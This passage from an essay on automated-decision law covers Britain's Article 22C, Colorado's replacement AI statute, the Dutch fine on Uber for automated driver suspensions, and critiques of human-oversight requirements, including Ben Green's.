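Britain loosened its rules in February 2026, and organisations there may now automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires them to inform the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention, but it doesn't specifically require them to give reasons. These safeguards apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the UK Parliament's *Human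 Rights and the Regulation of AI* inquiry that the new legislation had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. For loan applicants, the practical change may be smaller than she suggests, because the older rule also allowed automation when a contract required it.

Colorado has moved away from explanation too. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have made companies state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The replacement requires a plain description of the decision and the technology's role in it. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the new law also drops the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

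Colorado sets unusually specific requirements for human reviewers. They must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the available relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the system. They must also be able to learn the principal factors behind the system's output, though not its trade secrets. But the law doesn't require them to tell the person affected what those factors were, so a rejected applicant could get a careful review by someone who knows more than she does about why the system counted against her and still receive no reasons.

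She may have little means of objecting, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, a company must also first get 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general must issue rules on notices and reviews by January 1, 2027, and these may give more detail about what people will learn.

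### Reviewers who cannot understand the machine

Most of these laws give people some access to a human, so it matters what the human can add. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* that Uber's system suspended drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority objected to the "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about the automated decisions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026).

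Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost access over low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case gives little support to the argument from explanation, because the authority faulted the automation, whether or not the system was opaque. Article 22 would apply even to a rule that any driver could understand, such as one that removes drivers whose average rating falls below a minimum. A human reviewer is useful in such a case for reasons other than explanation, such as being able to notice that a customer gave a bad rating out of spite.

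The authority also did not have to decide whether a reviewer who doesn't understand a system is good enough. It had already argued, in a draft published for consultation in March 2025, that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports. A second draft, in April 2026, dealt separately with the right to an explanation.

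In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the ways these policies expect. The policies can even do harm, because the presence of a human makes a flawed system look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

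A House of Lords committee that examined technology in the justice system had a similar concern. It found considerable evidence that users were "failing to engage, in a meaningful way" with automated output, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The committee recommended training for lawyers and judges. Training may make people less inclined to defer to a machine, but they still can't learn a system's operative reasons if nobody knows them.

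Reviewers can sometimes manage without the software's reasons. If Uber's software suspends a driver for accepting trips that she never meant to complete, a staff member can look at the trip records, hear her side, decide whether she did it, and explain that decision. The driver may never learn why the software suspected her, but she gets a decision on the accusation and the reasons for it. The reviewer has replaced the machine's decision with her own, and her explanation is as reliable as people's explanations of their decisions generally are.

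This works because the dispute is about something that has already happened. A loan officer who reviews the 12 percent has no comparable evidence, since nobody can yet know whether the applicant would repay. If every entry is right, she must either trust a model whose prediction she can't explain or make her own prediction. She could explain her own, but judging by the studies Huq cites, it may well be worse.
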